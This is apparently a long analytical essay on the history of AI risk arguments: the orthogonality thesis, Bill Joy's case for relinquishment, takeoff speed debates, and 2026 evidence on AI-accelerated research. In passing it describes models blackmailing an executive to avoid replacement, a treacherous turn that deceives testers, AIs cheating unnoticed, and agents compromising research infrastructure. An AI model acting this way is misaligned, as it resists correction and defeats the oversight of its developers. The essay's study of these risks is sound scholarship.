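In 1998, Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that wanted only park benches, and he later named the general idea the *orthogonality thesis*. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible artificial intellects can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The thesis is that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The usual example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as it can.

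Even if such an AI thought it over, it might not decide that paperclips are a silly thing to want. Häggström (2021) explains why in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. To choose between goals, the AI needs a standard, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching to protecting ecosystems is nearly always a mistake.

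But a paperclip-making AI would change its goal if it expected that to result in more paperclips. A stronger AI might, for example, threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip-maker changes its goal, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) therefore distinguish two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in any environment. In the weak version, almost any such pair is possible in at least one environment. Threats like this one refute the strong version but not the weak one.

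All this assumes that an AI has a fixed final goal. Häggström concedes that this is somewhat circular. In 2008, a commenter called Roko objected to Yudkowsky that his own mind didn't work that way, and that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become optimizers.

### If there are moral facts

Häggström points out that three claims must be true for intelligence to make a superintelligence good. Some things must really be right or wrong, whatever anyone thinks. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover these moral facts, and knowing them must compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. If someone gave the first an even chance, and each of the others an even chance provided that the earlier ones held, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

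Even then, people might not survive. If the moral truth is that we should maximize pleasure, a superintelligence that obeyed it would turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström recounts that Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and give up the rest of the accessible universe.

If there are no moral facts, or if they don't motivate every reasoner, then a machine's goals depend on how people make it. The orthogonality thesis matters most in this situation, but it is only a claim about which goals are possible. Anyone who argues that unintended goals are likely has to show that the methods developers actually use tend to produce them. The thesis doesn't establish this, and it doesn't favour pessimism, since it also allows for a superintelligence that is devoted to people.

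Häggström also mentions a middle position from Stuart Armstrong. An AI that keeps revising its goals might settle on one of several stable sets, rather than on the single correct set or the set it started with. Developers would then have to work out which stable sets are good and start the AI close enough to one of the good ones.

### The case for virtuous machines

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a strong version of the objection. As Häggström reports it, they imagine a superintelligence that wants to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose it will realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realise that killing people is bad, since it needs general intelligence to outwit humanity, and general intelligence includes being good at ethics. They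 say the argument for AI risk uses this broad kind of intelligence to explain why the machine is dangerous, then switches to a narrow skill at reaching goals to explain why it has no morals.

Häggström replies that the machine can certainly consider whether killing is bad. Whether it agrees depends on what "bad" means to it. If it means "fewer games won", the claim that killing is bad is false. The three conditions led to the same conclusion, that a machine could write an excellent book on ethics and still not care, unless moral knowledge has a motivating power that other knowledge lacks.

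Yudkowsky's 1998 argument gives the realists some support. An AI that rewrites itself many times must carry its goals through every revision, and he thought that arbitrary goals would eventually be lost while justified ones would survive. A goal with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each revision has only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 300. But an AI that values its goal will take care to preserve it, and if the goal is lost, another arbitrary one could replace it.

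In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book, Hall argues that a smarter machine could be a better one, and his case doesn't depend on moral facts. He argues that ethics is largely practical knowledge about how to cooperate, and that people have become more peaceful over the past forty thousand years because their ideas improved, while their genes hardly changed. An AI could learn those lessons faster. It would have no inherited jealousy or rage, and because it might live indefinitely, it would have more to lose from being caught cheating.

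Hall also thinks that AIs would gain by trading with people, however productive the AIs became. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys in an hour, and your neighbour can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and he makes eight doohickeys. You then trade 12 of your widgets for his eight doohickeys. Without the trade, you would have needed an extra half-hour to make the goods you ended up with, and he would have needed an extra four hours to make his 12 widgets.

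This shows that trading can be better than having nothing to do with each other, but not that it is better than taking the neighbour's workshop, which someone strong enough could do. Hall concedes that large differences in power between AIs could remove the pressure to cooperate, and he expects corporations to build selfish ones. He also thinks that somebody will almost certainly build an AI without a conscience, "a superhuman psychopath". He thinks machines could be better than people if their makers start them off well, so even he doesn't claim that intelligence is enough to make a machine good.

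More recently, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objected that the paperclip story is highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence from values. In living things the two evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. That is a good reason to doubt that real minds consist of a general-purpose intelligence with a separate goal added. But wasps and tigers have values too, so a mind can have values without having any that are good for people.

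### What trained models show

Two experiments from 2025 used language models to test a modest version of the question. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant put security flaws into code without telling the user. When asked about unrelated matters, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. They trained a comparison model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class, and it did not behave this way. Both models learned to write the same kind of code, so a difference in skill doesn't explain the difference in behavior.

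Lynch and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. Many blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them. Some did so after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical. A moral realist can answer that these models have learned to talk about morality without understanding it. Still, if moral knowledge compels anyone who has it, the models should at least have hesitated more as they got better at describing morality.

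Good conduct is harder to interpret. Capable models are usually helpful and polite, but their makers train them to be, so this is weak evidence that intelligence causes good conduct. The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 show that such training can fail in very capable models.

Yudkowsky's 1997 argument fails because it rests on the claim that every smart enough mind will be good, and it gives no sound reason to believe that. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about what is possible, still stands. We don't yet know whether Hall's hope is justified, because that depends on whether developers can give a machine good values that last as it becomes more capable.

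## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, 2000

Most of the people who argued about the Singularity in the 1990s wanted it to happen. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, believed the same forecasts but was appalled by them. Kurzweil had helped alert him to the dangers. In April 2000 *Wired*, a magazine that usually promoted digital technology, published Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (Garreau, 2000) reported Joy's suggestion that new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Joy meant the warning to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb.

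Although Vinge had argued that bans on such research would fail, Joy proposed one. He called it *relinquishment*, which means giving up a line of research because of its dangers.

### Knowledge as the only ingredient

Joy was worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and he counted superintelligent machines under robotics. His argument starts from the growth of computing power. In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, a talk from October 1999 that he expanded for *Wired*, Joy (2000) predicted that by 2029 people could mass-produce computers a million times more powerful than the personal computers of the day. This prediction extends Moore's law, since thirty years contain twenty doublings of 18 months each, and 2²⁰ is about a million. He gave a vaguer date for AI that exceeds human intelligence, which he thought might well come "within the next century".

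Joy expected all three fields to become mostly a matter of computation. Biologists, for example, hoped to do genetic engineering on a computer instead of at a laboratory bench. As that happens, he told Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, the barrier to entry gets very low "and finally disappears completely". Nuclear weapons had been easier to contain because they required uranium processing and rare expertise, whereas the new technologies would need no large facilities or scarce materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, in a passage that Markoff (2000) quoted in the *New York Times*.

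The other new element was self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered flu makes copies of itself, as would a microscopic machine that could build them from nearby materials. Because nobody can recall them once they are released, the harm can grow far beyond the original act, which might be an accident.

When many people have access to a destructive technology, their number matters more than their average character. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), Joy pointed out that only two governments in the nuclear age had been able to destroy civilisation. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 0.2 per cent. If a hundred million people could make an equally destructive virus on their own computers, and only one in ten million wanted to, there would still be ten people who did. Joy didn't think defences could solve this,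 because a defender has to stop every virus, including unknown ones, while an attacker needs only one to get through.

AI fits this argument badly. Joy feared that superintelligent machines would compete with people for resources, and he thought it "only a small step" from one intelligent robot to a robot species. That danger would exist even if a single careful company owned the only such machine. Joy never quite separated it from the danger of misuse. He told Salon that he wasn't worried about commercial companies, only about "crazy people", but he told Walker that he feared an ordinary business venture with a disastrous outcome more than any megalomaniac. The two fears call for different remedies, since secret patents, which he suggested without much conviction, might keep dangerous knowledge from someone who would misuse it but would not protect against a company that had misjudged its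 own product.

Joy's general remedy, as Markoff quoted it, was to hold back the most dangerous fields by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He cited the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, and he wanted scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics. The precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Joy also told Markoff he doubted that anyone could restrain the commercial world.

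### "Decades away"

Joy told Salon that there wasn't much dispute about his analysis, and that people mostly said nothing could be done. But Kurzweil (2000) recalled in *Promise + Peril* that in many of the public discussions he had joined, he ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies weren't feasible. Such doubts were common in print too, especially about robots.

That April, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, published one of the best-known replies, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They called worries about robots premature and said useful nanotechnology was probably decades off. They thought computer science was about as far as it had ever been from a machine with the common sense, language or learning ability of a five-year-old. In a longer version, *Don't Count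 Society Out* (2001), they cited an MIT conference where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would "eventually displace human beings" as zero on a scale from zero to five.

Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, objected that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter, in a column excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. David Gelernter of Yale said at a Carnegie Mellon University conference in October that no computer would think until somebody worked out how to make it hallucinate, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000).

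Joy had asked whether people should build these things, and he was told that they couldn't, or not soon. The doubt about timing was reasonable on the evidence of 2000. Even Moravec, an optimist, described modest machines in a talk at Stanford that April, transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. In 1979 a robot cart had needed about five hours to cross thirty metres of cluttered room. By 2000 research robots could run up and down hallways for about a day before they got lost or stuck. He put their computing power at roughly the level of a guppy.

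Saying the dangers were "decades away" did not answer Joy's argument, though. He had told Salon that home-made diseases were 20 or 30 years away, and in his 1999 talk he had allowed up to a century for superhuman AI, so he and his critics barely disagreed about dates. He also had a reason for starting early, because he thought scientists had begun the Pugwash conferences on arms control about 15 years too late, in 1957, according to a quotation in *Manifest Technology*.

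The experts' answer of zero is harder to defend, because nothing known in 2000 could justify it for a question about what would "eventually" happen. Dertouzos was more careful in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, where he wrote that nobody had any basis for saying that machine intelligence would or would not arrive. But if so, it might arrive, and Joy's question still applies. Dertouzos also argued that people can't choose in advance which technologies to forgo, since they can't tell even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society. That ignorance is no better a reason for going ahead than for stopping.

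At Carnegie Mellon, most of the speakers assumed that smarter machines would come and argued over whether the machines would obey people or destroy them. Raj Reddy, who founded the university's Robotics Institute, predicted that they wouldn't come because people wouldn't want them enough to pay for them. He didn't see society investing billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. He was wrong, as companies have since spent far more than that trying to build superhuman AI.

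### Society's brakes

Brown and Duguid mainly accused Joy of tunnel vision, an objection that didn't depend on dates. They said he projected the technology forward and left out the governments, courts, markets and protesters that would shape it. They had good examples from nuclear power and genetically modified crops. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would power homes and cars. In 1974 nuclear experts still expected some 4,000 American power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable until consumers, regulators and farmers opposed them. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the corn got into the food supply.

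They also thought Joy had misunderstood replication. An organism spreads only where its surroundings allow, and a virus that kills its hosts too efficiently runs out of them. Artificial replicators would be feeble at first and would depend on carefully controlled conditions, which people could use to contain them. Thomas Malthus had made a similar mistake about human beings. By his figures, the population would grow 256-fold by 2000 while food production grew only ninefold. The population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace.

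This is a serious objection to Joy's fatalism, but the nuclear example is weaker than it seems. Protesters and regulators could slow nuclear power because reactors are enormous, expensive and easy to find. Joy's point was that the new technologies would be none of these. The crop example is a little closer to his case, but someone releasing a plague doesn't need willing customers, as a food company does.

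It is also unclear how far Brown and Duguid disagreed with Joy about what to do. The limits on technology they admired included treaties, regulations and halted research, which are the sort Joy wanted. They objected that he relied on individual scientists refusing to take part, which seemed weak compared with the threat he described, and they called for new institutions instead. They even allowed that a prophet like Joy might prevent the disaster he predicts by frightening people into action. If limits come about that way, someone has to warn of the danger before it is obvious.

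### Kurzweil's narrower limits

Kurzweil agreed that the machines were coming and were dangerous, but he rejected giving up whole fields of research. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. He said a ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people, such as terrorists. It would also deprive cancer patients of treatments and be "economic suicide" for any country that adopted it.

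Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment. Under guidelines from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, researchers would agree not to build devices that can replicate in a natural environment. In a related design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, a device carries no copy of its own instructions and must fetch them from a secure central server, so whoever runs the server can stop it from replicating. A ban on devices that replicate in a natural environment would sacrifice little, because most of the benefits of nanotechnology don't require them. Kurzweil would also add regulation, surveillance and research on defences.

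The narrow ban protects against accidents among people who observe it. Kurzweil relied on defences against everyone else, and his evidence was that antivirus software had kept the damage from computer viruses below a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people got from computers. He conceded that computer viruses don't usually kill anyone, but thought people would respond far more intensely to something that did.

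Moravec likewise expected that a thousand times as many people would work on stopping an engineered disease as had worked on creating it. But a delay can cancel out that advantage. If cases double every three days, a response that starts a month late faces an outbreak about a thousand times larger. And computer defences improved through repeated failures that people survived, which may not be possible with a plague.

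Moravec had a better argument against relinquishment, which he took from Joy. Moravec said that if these technologies need no special materials and can be developed on a small scale, the possibility of stopping them is "essentially zero". The features that make them so dangerous also make a ban nearly impossible to verify. Joy had no good answer and could say only that the alternative was worse.

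Max More addressed whether relinquishment would be desirable in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a small sacrifice insures against an unlimited loss. That reasoning works only if giving up the research sharply reduces the risk and requires little sacrifice. More thought that a partial ban would increase the risk by disarming responsible people, and would leave billions of people to disease and ageing. He added that he would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved humanity's odds, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". No forecast could settle that disagreement. Joy thought people may choose what is in their interest regardless of what evolution or profit seems to require, as they do when they pay for a social safety net.

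### The three technologies in 2026

Joy's warnings have held up best in genetics, though not completely. Editing genes has become cheap and routine, but making a dangerous virus still takes laboratory skill and materials as well as knowledge, and no engineered pathogen is confirmed to have caused an epidemic. The Covid-19 pandemic, whatever its origin, was a partial test of Kurzweil's defences. Scientists designed vaccines within weeks, but most people waited a year or more for one, and millions died. The quickest vaccines came from the kind of genetic research that a broad ban might have stopped.

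Joy was wrong about nanotechnology, at least so far. Kurzweil had reported a consensus among specialists that self-replicating machines would be feasible by the 2020s. Nobody has built one that could survive in the wild, and Brown and Duguid's doubts still look well founded. In a later interview quoted in Afflictor's *The City Becomes A Simulation Of Itself*, Joy said that the really dangerous nanotechnology was now genetic.

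Joy was wrong about robot bodies but much closer about machine intelligence. No robot species is in sight, but AI models now have most of the abilities that Brown and Duguid thought so remote. These abilities did not arrive in the way Joy expected. An ordinary personal computer is nowhere near a million times as powerful as one from 1999, and the most capable models depend on vast data centres that only a few companies can afford. Joy noticed this himself, saying in the same interview that a very big computer is "kind of like a time warp" because it lets a rich company do what a phone may do ten years later.

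For now, then, advanced AI is more like uranium processing than like a recipe for a virus, so it is easier to restrict than Joy's argument implied. Later calls to stop or slow AI development rely on this. In July 2026, for example, the nonprofit AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If Joy is right about the time warp, the opportunity to restrict AI in this way won't last.

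Joy's position has softened. Singularity Weblog's *Bill Joy At TED* summed up a talk he gave some years after the essay as "proceed with caution", and he has since invested in the company Nodra.AI, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *50 Years of Advancements*. His case for giving up entire fields has failed because he never showed how anyone could enforce it or why the loss would be worth it. A revised version of his warning still holds for engineered diseases and AI. No government has tried to give up only superintelligence, so whether people could do so is still unknown.

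## Sudden or gradual: how the case for worry was rebuilt between 2008 and 2020

Joy had worried about what millions of people might do with easily available knowledge. By 2008 Yudkowsky had nearly the opposite worry, that a single project would build a self-improving AI that would become impossible to resist within weeks. Over the next twelve years, many people who worried about AI stopped relying on this sudden leap in their arguments. Some of them asked whether it was a bad sign that they were still worried.

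### One basement or a whole economy

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether one AI project could get far ahead of everyone else. They argued on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Both expected that machines would eventually match people and that change would then be very fast.

Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI that improves its own program gets better at making further improvements, whereas a better plough doesn't make its designer any smarter. He also thought small changes in design could have enormous effects. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, yet only humans build rockets. A team with no obvious lead might therefore find the right design and become impossible to stop before anyone could copy the design.

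Hanson estimated from economic history that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every thousand years or so once they farmed, and every fifteen years under industry. Another shift of that size could cut the doubling time to weeks or months. But no single farm or factory took over the world in the earlier shifts, because ideas leaked and everybody depended on trade. Hanson expected the same with AI, because he thought intelligence was mostly a huge collection of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, too many for one team to produce alone.

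Hanson's best example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. By 1968 his team in California could demonstrate the mouse, linked documents and shared editing over video. Hanson argued that if tools that improve toolmaking could let a small group get far ahead of the rest of the world, Engelbart's team should have done so. But it lost its funding, and other people got rich from its ideas.

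Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because the tools helped people write, file and find things, but the brains that had to think of the next tool stayed the same. That seems right, so the example is good evidence only about tools that leave the thinking to people.

### A small model of the disagreement

Let C be the capability of the best AI, and suppose its rate of improvement depends on C itself:

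dC/dt = kC^p

Here k sets the overall pace and p is the strength of the feedback. Starting from C = 1, with k = 0.5 per year, capability grows like this:

| p | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.56 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.00 | infinite |

When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is 1, growth is exponential, and when p is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last, until C becomes infinite at a definite date. Yudkowsky's example from the 1990s, in which each doubling took half as long as the one before, is the case p = 2. No real machine becomes infinitely capable, so some limit left out of the equation, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow growth before that date.

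A more capable AI does more research, but the next improvement may also need more. If research effort grows as C^a and the difficulty of further progress as C^b, then the exponent p is a − b. Suppose doubling an AI's capability doubles the research it can do (a = 1) but makes the next step about 1.4 times as hard (b = 0.5). Then p is 0.5, and there is no explosion. Yudkowsky's remarks about brains amount to a claim that b is small, while Hanson had been saying since 1998 that people make the easy improvements first.

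It is hard to measure p. After six months the three curves differ by about 5 per cent, less than the error in most tests of AI. Capability also has no natural unit, so the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. Companies keep buying chips and hiring people, which raises k and can look like a high p. The value of p may also change over time if the easy ideas run out or AI takes over a task that had been limiting progress.

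The model also connects speed with Yudkowsky's claim about one project. If a rival follows the same curve six months behind, then after 1.9 years the leader is 1.3 times as capable as the rival when p is 1, and six times as capable when p is 2. This assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If ideas leak to rivals as Engelbart's did, Hanson could be right about who wins even if Yudkowsky is right about p.

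### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the fullest account of the sudden version. In his scenario, somebody builds an AI about as able as a person, and it soon becomes far more able than any person by running on more hardware or improving its own program. Nobody else has an AI nearly as able, so this one has what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*.

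What the AI does with this advantage depends on its final goal, which could be almost anything according to the orthogonality thesis. But agents with very different final goals share some sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. Because of this *instrumental convergence*, even a goal as mundane as making paperclips could be fatal to people. Testing the AI while it is weak might not help, since an AI with bad goals has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Bostrom calls this change the *treacherous turn*.

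Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found three features in this argument: the danger comes from a failure of *alignment* (making an AI's goals match what people intend), capability jumps sharply instead of growing smoothly, and the conclusion is that an existential catastrophe is likely, not just possible.

Much of the rest of the argument depends on a sudden jump in capability. Without it, rivals can probably keep up with the leader, and developers can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems. Some of these systems would presumably attempt a treacherous turn too early and fail, which would warn everyone.

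### Doubts from a sympathiser

Ben Garfinkel became interested in AI through *Superintelligence* and went to work at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In 2018 he presented his doubts about the case for worry in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* to an audience of effective altruists, whose movement was steering money and careers towards AI safety. He said the published case consisted mostly of one book and Yudkowsky's essays, that hardly any sceptical expert had answered it point by point, and that most of it was older than the recent rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

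He also believed the thought experiments put events in the wrong order. In the paperclip story, somebody has a superintelligent machine and then gives it a goal. In machine learning, developers usually choose the goal or the feedback first, and they guide the system as it becomes capable. They had also trained systems to do things that nobody could specify exactly, such as recognising faces, so he didn't see why a machine couldn't learn human preferences. His point about timing is good, but his point about preferences is weaker, because Bostrom's superintelligence would understand what people want without caring about it.

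Garfinkel went further in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He said the classic arguments tend to assume a "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky, in which AI barely affects the world until, within a month or even a day, somebody has a system with roughly human abilities. Garfinkel thought it at least as plausible that AI would take over a few more tasks each year. The first system able to do everything a person can do would then arrive in a world already full of systems that beat people at most things. Alternatively, general systems might never matter much, as Drexler had suggested, because specialised ones would do each job better.

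Gradual progress gives people time to prepare, though Garfinkel admitted that decades of warning had not solved climate change. He also expected relatively harmless failures to come before catastrophic ones. So far they have, and companies have sometimes reacted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July.

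Garfinkel also objected to the argument that an AI will probably have a bad goal because most possible goals are bad. He pointed out that most ways of setting the windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, but nobody expects to board a plane like that. The outcome depends on how people make the plane, and the same is true of an AI. Still, an engineer can see an open window, whereas nobody can yet reliably identify a large neural network's goals by inspecting it.

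### Worry without the jump

Others had meanwhile been building a case for worry that didn't depend on a sudden jump. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, expected a "slow" takeoff, meaning that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, had looked for sudden leaps in the history of technology and found that large ones were rare, though nuclear explosives were an example.

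Both kept alignment central to the argument. In Christiano's version, companies hand over more and more decisions to AIs that are good at hitting measurable targets. The AIs come to run the most important businesses and earn most of the money, and their decisions become too complicated for people to check. A company or country that slows down to fix this loses to one that doesn't, and people lose control gradually, with no identifiable moment when it happens.

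Christiano gives two reasons why people might not fix the problem while the AIs are still weak. One is competition, which Vinge also relied on. The other is that developers can most easily correct the faults they can see, so an AI that cheats in ways nobody notices stays in use. These reasons make a gradual loss of control possible, but Christiano's prediction is much less definite than Bostrom's, and it would be hard to tell early on whether it was coming true.

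After a conference in early 2019, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo realised that people there had quite different reasons for worrying. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, counted six, and thought that a person could believe any one of them without the others:

- **Maximisers:** a superintelligence that pursues a slightly wrong goal will seize control. This is the Yudkowsky and Bostrom argument, with its very fast takeoff.
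- **Target loading:** even if people knew exactly what goal they wanted, they don't know how to make an AI pursue it. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, and they mostly want other things.
- **Prosaic alignment:** Christiano's argument, which needs no breakthrough in the theory of intelligence.
- **Human safety:** no person, and perhaps no institution, would stay trustworthy with that much power for that long.
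- **Misuse:** an obedient AI could still design weapons or keep a dictator in power.
- **Large impacts:** something this important must be worth trying to influence.

Garfinkel had already attacked the last of these, arguing that an Englishman in 1780 who foresaw the industrial revolution could have done very little to improve its effects today. Ngo guessed that AI would be easier to influence, because it would develop faster and leave power in fewer hands.

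### Honest revision or a warning sign?

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel warned about what he called *justification drift*, in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing. He said such a community should suspect itself of motivated reasoning. Ngo agreed that this was a warning sign, though he called it weak evidence. The concern mattered in practice because by 2020 people were changing careers and giving millions of dollars. Garfinkel thought the older arguments had gaps and that some of the newer ones amounted to a couple of blog posts.

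Ngo also offered a more charitable reading, which he credited to Beth Barnes. It uses an analogy with people in the 1930s who worried about nuclear weapons before anyone had built them. Some might have feared deliberate use, and others an accident, a political crisis, or a chain reaction much bigger than the designers expected. They would have disagreed about nearly everything, and one of their fears would have proved mostly wrong, but they would have been right to worry.

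On balance, the charitable reading fits better. Most of the people who dropped the idea of a sudden jump were not the ones who had argued for it, and Yudkowsky never dropped it. Wiener had already explained in 1960 how people could lose control of machines without an intelligence explosion, so nobody needed to invent the gradual argument to save the conclusion. The conclusion also changed, since Bostrom had argued that catastrophe was likely, whereas Garfinkel ended up thinking only that the risk was plausible and neglected enough to be worth working on. Someone who cuts her estimate of disaster from 50 per cent to 5 may keep doing the same job, so steady interest doesn't prove that nobody changed their mind. Garfinkel's complaint about thin arguments was still fair, because a community that spends that much on a conclusion should have more than blog posts to support it.

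Some of the apparent change also came from confusion over words. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates progress that jumps from progress that is continuous but very fast. In the model, the curve for p = 2 has no jumps, but people would still have very little time to react near the end. Giving up the brain in a box therefore doesn't require giving up the intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* keeps the explosion and adds further dangers, such as a takeover by the people who control the superintelligence.

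### AI that does AI research

Hanson and Yudkowsky had to argue from the examples of ploughs, chimpanzees and Engelbart, but by 2026 there were measurements of how much research AI systems could do. OpenAI estimated that its coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work, succeeded without human help in 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. But OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates also varied by type of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

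These figures give some evidence about a, how much research AI can do, but none about b, how fast research gets harder. Even a is hard to estimate from them. If agents did 23 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.3 times as fast. At 46 per cent, it would go 1.85 times as fast. Real research has worse bottlenecks than this calculation assumes. OpenAI wrote in September that the tasks hardest to automate and the supply of computing power would come to hold back progress, and high-level planning was still a tiny part of what its agents did.

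A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

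Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, and only methods sped up, methods must now be improving three times as fast. But finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work must have sped up by three squared, or nine times. Cotra's own range was four to nine times, which she raised to perhaps ten because the easy ideas are already gone.

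Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, but METR (2026) had concluded in May that an earlier survey of the company's staff was little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people answer such questions badly. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figure that its model Claude "leads" about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. That figure is also hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up, which would mean saving 90 per cent of the researchers' time on the old mix of work. Perhaps Claude saves a lot of time on work that it doesn't lead.

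Calculating p from METR's result requires further assumptions. In the model, capability grows at a proportional rate of kC^(p−1). If capability rose tenfold while this rate doubled, and k stayed the same, then 10^(p−1) = 2 and p is about 1.3. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would put p between 1.04 and 1.46, and any of these values of p implies an eventual explosion. But the tenfold rise is only an assumption, and k probably changed, since METR thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. A single improvement in tools, followed by steady growth at the new pace, would produce the same doubling over one year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects the acceleration to continue. He concedes that a single improvement could explain the public models alone, but he thinks the unreleased ones rule it out.

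Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's figures to question AI benchmarks. Forecasters had used benchmarks to estimate the length of the tasks that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability. Their estimate was 33 times the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete at that rate in everyday research, and Naam found that the gap was growing. If the benchmarks exaggerate progress that much, they may exaggerate the acceleration too.

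The evidence shows that the feedback is real and already large, but not that p is above 1. It weakens Hanson's comparison with Engelbart, because the new tools do some of the thinking. Christiano's forecast also looks weaker, because AI is speeding up its own development while world output still grows by only a few per cent a year, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both have the feedback loop, and neither has pulled far ahead of the other. Whether one project will suddenly leap past everyone remains undecided, but it looks less likely than it did in 2008. The revised worry about alignment still stands, because it no longer depends on such a leap.

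## Too far off to worry about: AI researchers' timing doubts from 2014 to 2026

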